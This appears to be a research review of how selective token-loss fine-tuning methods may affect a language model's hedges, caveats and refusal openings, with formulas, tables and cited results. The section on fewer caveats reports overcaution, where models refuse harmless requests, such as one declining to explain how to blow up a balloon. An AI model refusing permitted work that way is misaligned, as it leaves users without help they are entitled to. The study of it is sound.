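# Do caveats, hedges and refusals survive training losses that drop low-signal tokens?

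## What does it mean to drop tokens from the loss, and which words are at stake?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the model on a vast body of general text, then post-train it on narrower material to turn it into an assistant that can follow instructions, answer questions and decline some requests. Ordinary post-training gives every token of an example response equal weight. Many recent methods instead use a selective loss, a training objective that ignores response tokens judged to carry little signal or gives them far less weight.

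Some wording that matters for safety might seem easy to discard on that view. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", "please see a doctor" and "I can't help with that" are short and formulaic, and they rarely affect whether a maths or coding answer is correct. Whether a model keeps producing them after selective training depends first on how dropping a token affects learning.

### Next-token prediction and the stages of post-training

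Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. When the model trains on a finished example, the token probability pₜ is the probability it gives to the token that actually appears at position t. The cross-entropy loss at that position is −log pₜ, which is zero when pₜ is 1 and grows as pₜ falls. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

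Post-training usually combines several stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses.
- Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own responses and strengthens those that earn a high reward, whether from a learned reward model or from an automatic check of the answer.
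- Distillation trains a student model to match the predictions of a teacher model.

The order of training stages varies. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a pipeline for a small agentic model that uses SFT, then distillation, then reinforcement learning. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes SFT followed by preference optimisation as the common practice.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by where the training text comes from. Off-policy methods, such as SFT, use text from outside the model, which can show it behaviour it doesn't yet produce reliably. On-policy methods, such as most reinforcement learning, use the model's own fresh outputs. The difference matters a lot for rare phrases, because a reward can't strengthen a caveat that the model never writes.

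### Masks and weights

*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) writes the loss for many fine-tuning objectives as −Σ wₜ log pₜ, where wₜ is the weight of token t. Standard SFT sets every weight to 1. A mask is the special case in which each weight is either 1 or 0, and tokens with weight 0 drop out of the loss.

*CODEBLOCK* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned coding models with a mask that kept only about 6.9% of response tokens in the loss, and the results beat training on all the tokens in each of five model settings. It averages the loss over the kept tokens alone, so the update comes entirely from them. This is good evidence that most tokens in a coding response can be dropped without hurting coding performance. However, the comparison rests on six code-generation benchmarks, which would detect a broken program but not a missing warning.

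A token masked from the loss stays in the context. If "probably" is masked in the training sentence "The bridge probably dates from 1840", the model still trains on predicting "dates" with "probably" in the text before it. It learns how a sentence continues after a hedge, but gets no training at that position in producing the hedge. Similarly, if the first words of a refusal are masked, the model learns to explain a refusal that has already begun, but gets no training from those words in starting one.

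Deleting a word like "probably" from the data is different from masking it, though the two are easy to confuse. Deletion trains the model on "The bridge dates from 1840", so it learns to state the date without the hedge, whereas masking only removes the training signal at "probably". Several experiments relevant to hedges and refusals used deletion or missing data, so their results only partly apply to masking.

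### The gradient, and two ways to lose a behaviour

Before it produces probabilities, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every vocabulary item. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the standard result for the gradient: with respect to the logit of item v, the derivative of the loss is

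p(v) − 1 if v is the target token, and p(v) otherwise.

Gradient descent pushes the target token's logit up by an amount proportional to 1 − pₜ, where pₜ is the target's probability, and pushes each competing token's logit down in proportion to that token's own probability. A target with probability 0.02 therefore gets an upward push of 0.98, almost twenty times the 0.05 that a target with probability 0.95 gets. A token weight multiplies all these pushes, and masking the token sets them to zero.

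Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that this is why SFT picks up new patterns quickly and also why it is fragile. The strongest corrections go to the tokens the model gave the lowest probability, which include useful novelties, arbitrary choices of phrasing and mistakes. Much of the case for selective losses starts from that observation.

The same formula separates two ways in which safety wording can be lost. The first is a failure of acquisition. Suppose the training text contains a hedge to which the model gives a probability of 0.02. Full SFT would push that probability up almost as hard as the loss can. Masking the hedge removes that push, and the model does not learn the behaviour unless it picks it up from other examples.

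Now suppose the model already gives the hedge a probability of 0.95. Masking it removes a push of only 0.05. But if training on other tokens lowers the hedge's probability to 0.60, the unmasked loss gives a push of 0.40, eight times the original, and the push keeps growing as the probability falls further. Masking an easy token therefore sacrifices little learning, but it puts retention at risk by removing the correction that held the behaviour in place.

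In the retention case, masking a hedge does no harm unless something else in training makes the hedge less likely, since a masked position contributes no gradient. Even then, if a method rescores tokens during training and drops only the easy ones, a hedge that becomes less likely stops being easy and returns to the loss. A method that scores tokens once, before training, doesn't bring the hedge back.

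In reinforcement learning, the factor on each token can be negative, so the update can lower the probability of a token the model has just written. Masking a hedge prevents this decrease when the response scores low, but it also prevents the hedge from being reinforced when the response scores high.

### Where the downward push comes from

One source is softmax, which slightly lowers the logit of "perhaps" at every position where it is not the target. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that these small, consistent pushes can add up because the standard optimiser, Adam, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradient and so turns small, steady gradients into full-sized steps. When they trained models on Korean text, freezing the part of the output vocabulary table with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of six settings, with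 no loss of new learning.

This mechanism is probably weak for hedges unless a mask removes nearly every instance of them. Han and colleagues studied tokens that were rare in the new data, whereas words like "might" and "sorry" are common in English and will usually remain as targets somewhere. When the researchers switched to Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, freezing the output table prevented less than 3% of the forgetting in the models that keep separate tables for input and output.

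Training text that shows an alternative to a behaviour pushes a model away from that behaviour more strongly than a mask alone. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. Early in fine-tuning, the deleted rules fell from about half of the models' output to almost none. The models' internal representations of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more training steps, and the models could still interpret the deleted rules in a prompt. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly. A mask alone would not teach an alternative, but a dataset of confident answers to maths problems does, because it teaches the model to answer without hedging. If the analogy holds, a model could stop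 expressing doubt well before it lost any internal representation of doubt.

### Entropy and reference models

A token's probability alone doesn't show why the token is unlikely, but a selection rule can also use entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token distribution is. It is defined as H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over the vocabulary. For a training token with probability 0.02, entropy is high if the model spreads its probability over fifty reasonable continuations and low if it puts 0.97 on a single different word. The low-entropy case is a confident conflict, meaning that the training text contradicts a firm prediction. A hedge before an answer the model would otherwise state outright could well be a confident conflict.

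Many methods also use a reference model, a second model whose predictions serve as a point of comparison. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) illustrates two uses of a frozen copy of the original model. One is to mask the training tokens to which the copy assigns the lowest probability, and the other is to penalise the model in training when its predictions drift from the copy's. Such a penalty could in principle keep the probability of a masked hedge near its original value. But it applies only to prompts in the training set and, as the paper notes, does not constrain behaviour elsewhere. A penalty computed on translation data therefore does little to preserve caveats in medical answers.

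### Hedges, caveats and refusal openings

A hedge marks a statement as uncertain. *MetaFaith* (2025), a study of how models put uncertainty into words, gives the example "I'm not entirely sure, but..." Hedges matter for safety because people act on answers. OpenAI's published specification of model behaviour (2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. To be useful, a hedge has to appear in the right places. One measure of this is calibration, the match between how confident a model is (or says it is) and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model says it is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them are correct. MetaFaith's prompts are designed for a slightly different goal, which is to make the wording reflect the model's internal confidence. A model can meet that goal and still be wrong more often than its wording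 suggests, if its internal confidence is too high.

A caveat is a warning, disclaimer or referral attached to an answer. Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave gives the example of a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about medication overdoses. With no other instructions, the model should probably answer clearly, perhaps with caveats about care around medication thresholds. The document also says that Claude should always refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when there is a risk to human life.

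A refusal opening is the first few tokens of a response that declines a request, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", an example from *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026). A rationale usually follows, and training can affect the two parts differently, partly because safety training acts heavily on the first few tokens.

The wording of refusals has also changed. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. About 90% of the refusals were explicit, and their automated judge classified none as hedged. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 this had fallen to between 0% and 4%. A test that detects refusals by searching for "I'm sorry" would now miss most refusals from these two companies' models.

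### Hedges for the reader and "wait" in a reasoning trace

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before the answer. Both can contain expressions of doubt, and most experiments on training losses count the ones in the trace. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical list of ten epistemic markers: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model produced about 180 of them per maths problem, in responses averaging about 13,000 tokens.

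Half of the words on that list would pass as hedging in an answer to a user, while the rest, including "wait" and "check", mostly signal a change of direction or a second look. Because these help with problem-solving, a reward for correct answers may sustain them. The same reward does not directly encourage "I'm not certain about this" in the final answer, where the phrase cannot change the result. So a drop in markers inside traces is weak evidence of a drop in hedges that users read, and vice versa. Some studies separate the two. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), for instance, takes a model's stated confidence only from the text after its reasoning.

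### When fewer is better

A drop in these phrases is not necessarily harmful, since Anthropic's document names excessive warnings, disclaimers and caveats as faults, along with refusing reasonable requests over unlikely harms. Needless refusal is also common. In safety tests reported in the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) found three models that refused more than half of a set of biology prompts written to be legitimate research requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89, across 32 leading systems, between a model's safety score and its rate of refusing harmless requests.

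Refusal openings may be part of the reason models refuse harmless prompts. Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety responses. The model trained on refusals with both an opening statement and a rationale complied with 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in one test set, and it declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model trained on rationales alone complied with 71%. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The researchers removed the openings from the text instead of masking them, so the model was trained to respond without one.

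## How do selective losses choose which tokens to drop?

A selective loss needs a rule that gives each response token a score or weight. The rules proposed for supervised training disagree about which tokens carry little signal, so one rule may drop a token that another values. One method drops tokens the model already predicts well, another drops those that are too hard to learn, a third drops those that contradict a confident prediction, and a fourth drops those that have little to do with the prompt.

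### Excess loss in Rho-1

This line of work began with pretraining. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, gave TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and tracked its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. They sorted these tokens by how the loss moved:

- 51% had a low loss throughout, so the model had already learned them.
- 26% went from a high loss to a low one.
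- 12% went from a low loss to a high one.
- 11% had a high loss throughout, probably because the context doesn't determine them.

Only about a quarter of the tokens, then, were ones the model was visibly learning. To find such tokens in advance, Lin and colleagues trained a reference model on a small, high-quality corpus and computed each token's excess loss, which is its loss under the model in training minus its loss under the reference model:

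excess loss = log (p_reference / p_model).

If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the model in training gives it 0.2, the excess loss is log 3, or about 1.1. If both give it 0.95, or both give it 0.02, the excess loss is zero. Only the tokens with the highest excess loss in each batch count toward the loss, so the rule drops tokens the model already predicts well and tokens that even the reference model predicts poorly.

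Lin and colleagues kept 60% of tokens for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral-7B. TinyLlama's average accuracy on a set of maths tests was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same text. Mistral's was 66.2%, compared with 55.8%.

Which tokens count as signal depends heavily on the reference corpus. The maths runs used a reference corpus of half a billion tokens of maths text, some of it synthetic. The general runs used one of 1.9 billion tokens from open datasets, including collections of instructions and answers. A phrase can score highly if it is common in the reference corpus but tends to score low if it is missing, however useful it is.

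### Familiar phrases as labelling errors

*Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to SFT. It treats each token as having a hidden label, 1 if it is worth learning and 0 if it isn't. Ordinary SFT in effect labels every response token 1. Pang and colleagues consider many of those labels wrong, because pretraining has already taught the model common patterns and high-frequency phrases. They worry that such phrases outweigh task-specific words, so that the model writes answers that look right but miss the point.

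To estimate which tokens are good, the paper fine-tuned a base model on 10,000 examples and used the result as the reference model. A token's score is its loss under the base model minus its loss under the reference model. The paper kept the 60% of tokens with the highest scores. This assumes that the reference model is better than the base model, so that a token the reference model predicts better is a good token.

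A theoretical bound describes the trade-off. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error after training is at most

η + √(2 log(4/δ) / M),

where η is the share of tokens with wrong labels and M is the number of tokens. Cleaning lowers η but also leaves fewer tokens to learn from, so it pays off when the labels improve by more than the smaller sample costs.

Pang and colleagues rank tokens across the whole dataset, whereas their version of the Rho-1 rule keeps a fixed share of each example. Ranking across the dataset can therefore remove every token of an example that has no high-scoring ones, which could happen to a one-line refusal made of stock phrases. The cut-off is also very close to zero, at roughly 0.0003 to 0.001 in their plots, so a familiar phrase is kept if the first round of fine-tuning made it even slightly more likely. The dropped 40% are tokens whose loss barely fell, stayed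 the same or rose during that round.

In a second version, self-evolving cleaning, the researchers split the data into five parts and updated the reference model after each one. What the model learns early then affects which tokens it trains on later, a feedback loop that Pang and colleagues call a Matthew effect, in which the rich get richer and the poor get poorer. With Llama-3.2-3B, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 45.5 to 51.1 over four rounds, while the score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 57.3 to 56.2. A behaviour that is rare in the first part of the data might be dropped more and more in later rounds, though the experiments did not test that.

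When Pang and colleagues replaced their own reference model with a stronger one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average benchmark score of the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 52.0 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.9 from training on every token. They suspect a mismatch between the Llama model's strengths and their data.

### Comparing the model with its own past

Training a reference model costs time, so Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ssToken*, compare the model with an earlier version of itself. Their score, retrospective excess loss, is

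log (p_now / p_earlier),

where the earlier version, in their experiments, is the base model before fine-tuning. A token ranks highly if the model has already become better at predicting it.

ssToken adds a second score based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. For each response token, the method measures how much of the attention in one of the model's deeper layers goes to the prompt. Qin and colleagues reason that a token closely tied to the prompt probably matters for following the instruction, even if its loss is unremarkable. By that measure, wording that would fit any prompt probably ranks low. The final score gives the two parts equal weight, and the method keeps the top 60% of each response, or 80% for the largest model.

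Across four models, ssToken beat training on all tokens by 0.75 to 2.15 points on the average of ten benchmarks. With Llama-3.2-3B, training on all tokens scored 50.4. Selecting tokens by attention alone scored 51.3, by loss alone 52.0, and by an equal mixture of the two 52.5.

When training makes a model less likely to produce a phrase it used to know, the phrase's excess loss rises under Rho-1, which can bring it back into training. ssToken's loss score looks similar, but it turns negative in this case, so the phrase is more likely to be dropped unless its attention score is high enough to keep it. Self-evolving cleaning has the same weakness because it also compares the latest model with a fixed base. Rescoring tokens during training therefore protects old behaviour only if a token's score rises when the model forgets it.

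### Weighting tokens by their probability

Other methods keep every token in the loss but change its weight. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiplies each token's loss by the token's own probability:

loss = −p log p, with the first p treated as a constant.

The argument for multiplying the loss by p is based on a mathematical resemblance between SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT resembles reinforcement learning in which a response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the training example exactly and 0 otherwise, and the reward is then divided by the probability of the response. Dividing by the probability makes the update very large when the model assigns the example a low probability, and multiplying by p cancels that division.

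The gradient of −log p is −(1/p)∇p, and DFT's extra factor of p reduces it to −∇p. DFT therefore maximises the token's probability, whereas SFT maximises its logarithm. The upward push on the target token's logit becomes p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A token with probability 0.02 gets a push of about 0.02 under DFT, compared with 0.98 under SFT.

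Wu and colleagues liken this to learning from noisy demonstrations, where examples that are hard to fit are more likely to be mistakes. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9 on five maths benchmarks before training, 18.0 after SFT and 31.6 after DFT. DFT also outperformed SFT on four other models, and in most of the paper's coding and visual reasoning tests.

Factual knowledge was the exception. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces what the model already predicts, which doesn't help when the aim is to teach it something new. This seriously limits DFT for teaching any behaviour the model does not yet show, including caution.

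DFT also raised the model's probabilities for some tokens in its training text and lowered them for others. The tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. The researchers suggest that training need not closely fit words that serve grammar more than meaning.

Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR) follows a similar principle with an adjustable strength. As *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, a token with loss ℓ gets the weight

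w = exp(−ℓ/τ), with a minimum of 0.01,

where τ is the median of the average losses of the sequences in the batch. *PriFT* (2026) rewrites the weight, before any minimum, as p^(1/τ), which makes the link to DFT plain. When τ is 1, the two weights are the same. When the model already fits the batch well and τ is 0.5, the weight is p², so TALR becomes harsher on hard tokens as the overall loss falls.

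Some of the benefit of such weights may come from making smaller updates. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Galician, then measured its Galician skill in head-to-head comparisons with the original model and its change on four general benchmarks. SFT scored 89.0% on Galician but lost 14.3 points on the general benchmarks. TALR scored 77.5% and lost 0.9 points, almost the same as SFT with a small learning rate, which scored 77.5% and lost 0.7. DFT did better than either, scoring 80.0% and gaining 2.4 points.

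### Entropy and confident conflicts

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, argue that a rule based on probability alone can't distinguish confident conflicts from tokens the model is unsure about and could usefully learn. They found many confident conflicts in SFT data and few in text the model had written itself.

To see whether these conflicts cause forgetting, they first ran a pilot. They masked the tokens in the bottom 15% for both entropy and probability, and trained on the rest. This nearly eliminated the loss of general ability on their benchmarks.

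A hard mask also throws away useful training signal, so Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) uses a soft weight:

w = H_top-20 / ln 20,

where H_top-20 is the entropy over the model's 20 most likely tokens and ln 20, about 3.0, is the largest value it can take. The weight is near 1 when the model is unsure and near 0 when it is confident. It is just as low when the model is confident and right, so EAFT also gives little weight to familiar tokens.

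Diao and colleagues trained three models on 19,000 maths problems, using answers that a larger model wrote and the researchers checked for correctness. Each cell in the table below gives the average maths score after training, followed by the change in the average general score.

| Model (maths score before training) | SFT | DFT | TALR | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (68.3) | 69.4, −4.6 | 63.5, −3.0 | 64.4, −4.9 | 69.3, −1.0 |
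| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (43.8) | 66.5, −3.2 | 55.3, −4.1 | 59.5, −4.9 | 65.5, −1.1 |
| GLM4-9B-0414 (34.5) | 40.1, −6.0 | 36.4, −8.4 | 40.0, −5.1 | 39.4, −3.9 |

EAFT came within about one point of SFT on maths and caused less forgetting on all three models. In medical and tool-use training, it also scored about the same as SFT on the target task and caused less forgetting.

However, the general score averages only three tests: MMLU, IFEval (which measures how well a model follows checkable instructions), and a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to. SFT lowered Qwen3-4B's scores by 0.6 points on MMLU, 1.5 on IFEval and 10.7 on the pronoun test, so most of the forgetting that EAFT prevented was on the pronoun test.

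The weak maths results for DFT also contrast with those of Wu and colleagues. This may be because Diao and colleagues had filtered their data for correct answers, so fewer of the low-probability tokens were mistakes worth ignoring. The TALR results are harder to interpret because Diao and colleagues describe TALR as focusing on hard tokens, but the formula for it in *Good SFT*, *PriFT* and *Probability-Entropy Calibration* gives hard tokens less weight.

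A further experiment suggests that not all low-entropy tokens are harmful. When Diao and colleagues masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, the maths score was 65.6, compared with 69.3 for EAFT. They conclude that confident conflicts carry information the model needs for the new task. But this mask also removed easy tokens, so the experiment can't show whether the lower score came from losing those or the confident conflicts.

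In the maths data, the confident conflicts were mostly specific names such as "Jayden", rare terms and noise. High-entropy tokens included abstract verbs such as "vary" and "depends", and words that connect reasoning steps.

Diao and colleagues state that EAFT is the wrong tool for any training meant to override a model's confident belief, such as correcting an outdated fact. If the original model is confidently wrong, EAFT may preserve the error. Teaching an overconfident model to express doubt seems like the same kind of override, although they did not test it.

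### Two rules that point the other way

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) masks the high-entropy tokens that EAFT favours. It also uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and masks tokens where that divergence is high. Masking did not leave the model's predictions at those positions alone. Their entropy still fell, and they still drifted from the base model, because training on the other tokens changed the parameters that all positions share. The method therefore adds a penalty on the masked tokens:

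average over masked tokens of KL(model in training ‖ base model).

This is direct evidence that the model's prediction for a masked token can change even when that token provides no training signal. The penalty applies at exactly these masked positions.

*Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) reverses DFT and TALR by giving hard tokens more weight. It uses the token's loss under the frozen base model, ℓ_base, and sets

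w = (1 − α) + α · ℓ_base / (average ℓ_base in the response),

where α runs from 0, which is ordinary SFT, to 1. The paper's reasoning is that a high loss marks a gap in the base model's ability, while formatting and common vocabulary need little further training. DFT treats the same high loss as a likely sign of noise.

### One token, five different pushes

The formulas are easiest to compare on invented examples. The table shows the upward push on the target token's logit in three situations:

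- **Familiar:** the target has probability 0.95, and five other words have 0.01 each.
- **Uncertain:** the target is one of twenty words with probability 0.05 each.
- **Conflict:** the target has probability 0.02, another word has 0.97 and a third has 0.01.

| Rule | Familiar | Uncertain | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| DFT | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| TALR (τ = 0.5) | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
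| EAFT | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.050 |
| Extra weight on hard tokens (α = 1, average loss 0.5) | 0.005 | 5.7 | 7.7 |

Only the comparison within a row matters, because a different learning rate would rescale the whole row. SFT pushes the uncertain and conflicting tokens almost equally, while EAFT pushes the uncertain token 19 times as hard as the conflicting one. The familiar token gets the largest push of the three under TALR and by far the smallest under the rule that favours hard tokens.

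The soft weights also differ from SFT in how they respond when a familiar phrase becomes less likely. Suppose a phrase starts with a probability of 0.95 and gradually loses probability to a single alternative. Under SFT, the push to restore the phrase keeps growing. Under DFT, the push grows only until the probability reaches 0.50, then shrinks to 0.02 when the probability is 0.02. Under EAFT, it peaks at about 0.14 when the probability is near 0.3, then falls to about 0.03. Both methods counteract a small drop in probability but do little to reverse it once the model is confident in the alternative.

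### What the benchmarks can detect

These methods all improved some scores, but the scores mostly count correct answers.

| Method and paper | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Rho-1 (Lin and colleagues) | Maths tests including GSM8K, MATH and SVAMP, and 15 general tasks |
| Token Cleaning (Pang and colleagues) | MMLU, TruthfulQA, TyDiQA, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, BoolQ, LogiQA |
| ssToken (Qin and colleagues) | TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, TyDiQA, Winogrande, HellaSwag, LogiQA, AGIEval |
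| DFT (Wu and colleagues) | Maths: Math500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023. Code: HumanEval, HumanEval+, MultiPL-E. Visual reasoning: MathVerse, MathVision, WeMath. Facts: Natural Questions |
| EAFT (Diao and colleagues) | Maths: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GSM8K. Medicine: MedMCQA, MedQA, PubMedQA. Tool use: BFCL v3. General: MMLU, IFEval, CLUEWSC |

The papers on Token Cleaning, ssToken and EAFT do not measure refusals, hedging or calibration. Wu and colleagues say that DFT trades aggressive fitting of rare tokens for better calibration, but the accuracy scores they report can't confirm this. The closest EAFT test to hedging is PubMedQA, which asks models to answer research questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe". EAFT scored 77.2 and SFT 78.0, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether either model used "maybe" correctly.

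As a control in the Token Cleaning experiments, Pang and colleagues trained three models on a random 60% of tokens. Each model's average score stayed within half a point of its score with full training, so such benchmarks are unlikely to detect the loss of a few cautious phrases.

TruthfulQA comes closest to a safety measure, and both Token Cleaning and ssToken report it. Its questions invite common misconceptions. The results depend on the model family:

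- In Pang and colleagues' tests, self-evolving cleaning raised the score over full training from 43.3 to 51.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, from 47.5 to 59.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 43.7 to 45.4 for Mistral-7B.
- In Qin and colleagues' tests, ssToken raised it from 44.0 to 47.4 and from 49.0 to 55.6 for the same two Llama models. For Qwen-2.5-7B it made almost no difference (50.5 and 50.8), and for Qwen-2.5-14B it lowered the score slightly, from 53.8 to 53.0.
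- On Qwen-2.5-7B, the Rho-1 and Token Cleaning rules scored about four points below full training. Both Qwen models had scored higher before any fine-tuning, at 56.3 and 58.5.

Llama-3.2-3B's score rose steadily as ssToken kept fewer tokens, from 44.0 with all tokens to 53.8 with 20%. At least on the Llama models, there is no sign that dropping tokens makes misconceptions more likely.

But both papers used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which the model writes nothing and is scored on the probabilities it assigns to ready-made answers. This score can show whether a model favours a true statement over a popular falsehood, but not whether the model would admit to being unsure, add a warning or decline a harmful request.

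## Do caveats, hedges and refusals look like low-signal tokens?

The usual benchmarks would miss it if a model stopped using a few cautious phrases, so it helps to check how those phrases score on the measures that selection rules use (token probability, entropy and excess loss). Researchers have measured refusal openings fairly well, hedges only in part, and caveats hardly at all. The scores also depend on the model, since the opening tokens of a refusal are among the easiest to predict for a model that already refuses and can be among the hardest for one that doesn't.

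### Refusals in models that already refuse

Safety training makes the first token of a refusal very predictable. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and testing dialogue agents, includes a small test of Llama-3 8B Instruct. The model's first token was "I" with probability 0.95 on harmful requests, while the most likely first token on harmless requests, "Here", had a probability of 0.26.

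Kim and Kim fine-tuned models with and without refusal openings, then measured the entropy of the first token. The table shows the average entropy for harmful prompts and for ordinary instructions.

| Base model | Harmful, trained with openings | Harmful, trained on rationales alone | Ordinary, trained with openings | Ordinary, trained on rationales alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
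| Mistral-7B | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

With natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.04 means that one token has a probability of about 0.99. Both sets of models refused nearly all the harmful prompts, so the low entropy comes from the stock opening, not from refusing. Only 256 safety examples were needed to produce it. On harmless prompts that sound alarming, entropy was 0.16 to 0.25 with the stock openings and 0.51 to 0.84 without them, so some of that certainty carries over to requests the model should answer.

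Whole refusals are also more predictable than harmful answers. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around safety training) on four safety-trained models and averaged the entropy over all the tokens in each response.

| Model | Mean entropy, safe refusals | Mean entropy, harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 |
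| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 |

The gaps are between 0.6 and 1.0 standard deviations, so the two kinds of response overlap considerably. Because the entropies are averaged over responses, they don't give the entropy of a refusal's opening. A refusal averaging 0.477 could have an opening with entropy close to zero, followed by a much less predictable explanation.

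Shen and colleagues also found that entropy was lowest for words that express refusal or name a risk, higher for general vocabulary, and highest for words that signal compliance, such as "sure" and "steps". This is the closest thing to a measurement of warnings in a safety-trained model, but the lowest group combines "I cannot" and "sorry" with "dangerous", "illegal" and "risk", so its low entropy may come mainly from the refusal openings. The words also come from responses to jailbreak attempts, so the result may not apply to a caveat in an ordinary medical answer.

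A training experiment supports the link between confidence and refusal. When Shen and colleagues rewarded Llama-3.1-8B for low-entropy responses, the share of attacks it resisted rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. Rewarding high entropy lowered it to 72.1%, though maths and coding scores fell too. So when this model is under attack, its most confident responses are mostly refusals. The researchers also found that too much low-entropy training makes models refuse harmless questions.

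By these measures, the opening of a refusal in a safety-trained model looks like the tokens that selective losses treat as already learned. Diao and colleagues describe the low-entropy words in their training data as mainly syntax and fixed patterns, and a stock refusal is also a fixed pattern.

### The same words in a model without safety training

The answer is very different for a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions. They had the post-trained model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and preceding text, then recorded how it ranked the chosen token.

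Of the tokens chosen by the chat version of Llama-2-7B, 77.7% were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens ranked lower than third. These "shifted" tokens were mostly stylistic, such as greetings and linking words, but they also included much of the wording of caveats, hedges and refusals: "sorry", "cannot", "apolog" (the start of "apologise"), "however", and "Rem" (the start of the "Remember" that introduces a closing reminder). Most words that carried the facts of an answer were not shifted.

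A token that ranks fourth or lower has a probability of at most 0.25, because three or more other tokens are at least as likely. DFT would therefore give it at most a quarter of the weight it gets under SFT, and often much less. So for a base model, the first words of refusals and caveats are often among the hard tokens that DFT and TALR downweight.

Ranks don't show what EAFT would do, because they don't measure the model's entropy. The study covers 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and doesn't count disclaimers separately from other stylistic words.

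The rest of a cautious phrase is usually easier to predict than its start. Lin and colleagues found that the gap between the base and post-trained models shrank as a response went on. Soon after the fifth token, the post-trained model's choice ranked within the base model's top five on average. They conclude that a base model behaves much like its post-trained version once it has a suitable opening to continue. A selection rule might therefore drop the "Remember" that starts a caveat and keep the advice that follows, or do the reverse. Dropping the first word matters more, because that word determines whether the response includes the caveat.

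These shifted tokens should score high on excess loss. If the reference model in Token Cleaning has trained on refusals and caveats, their opening words should score among the highest. The concern in Token Cleaning about familiar phrases applies to wording that models have already learned in pretraining, but they learn much safety wording only in post-training.

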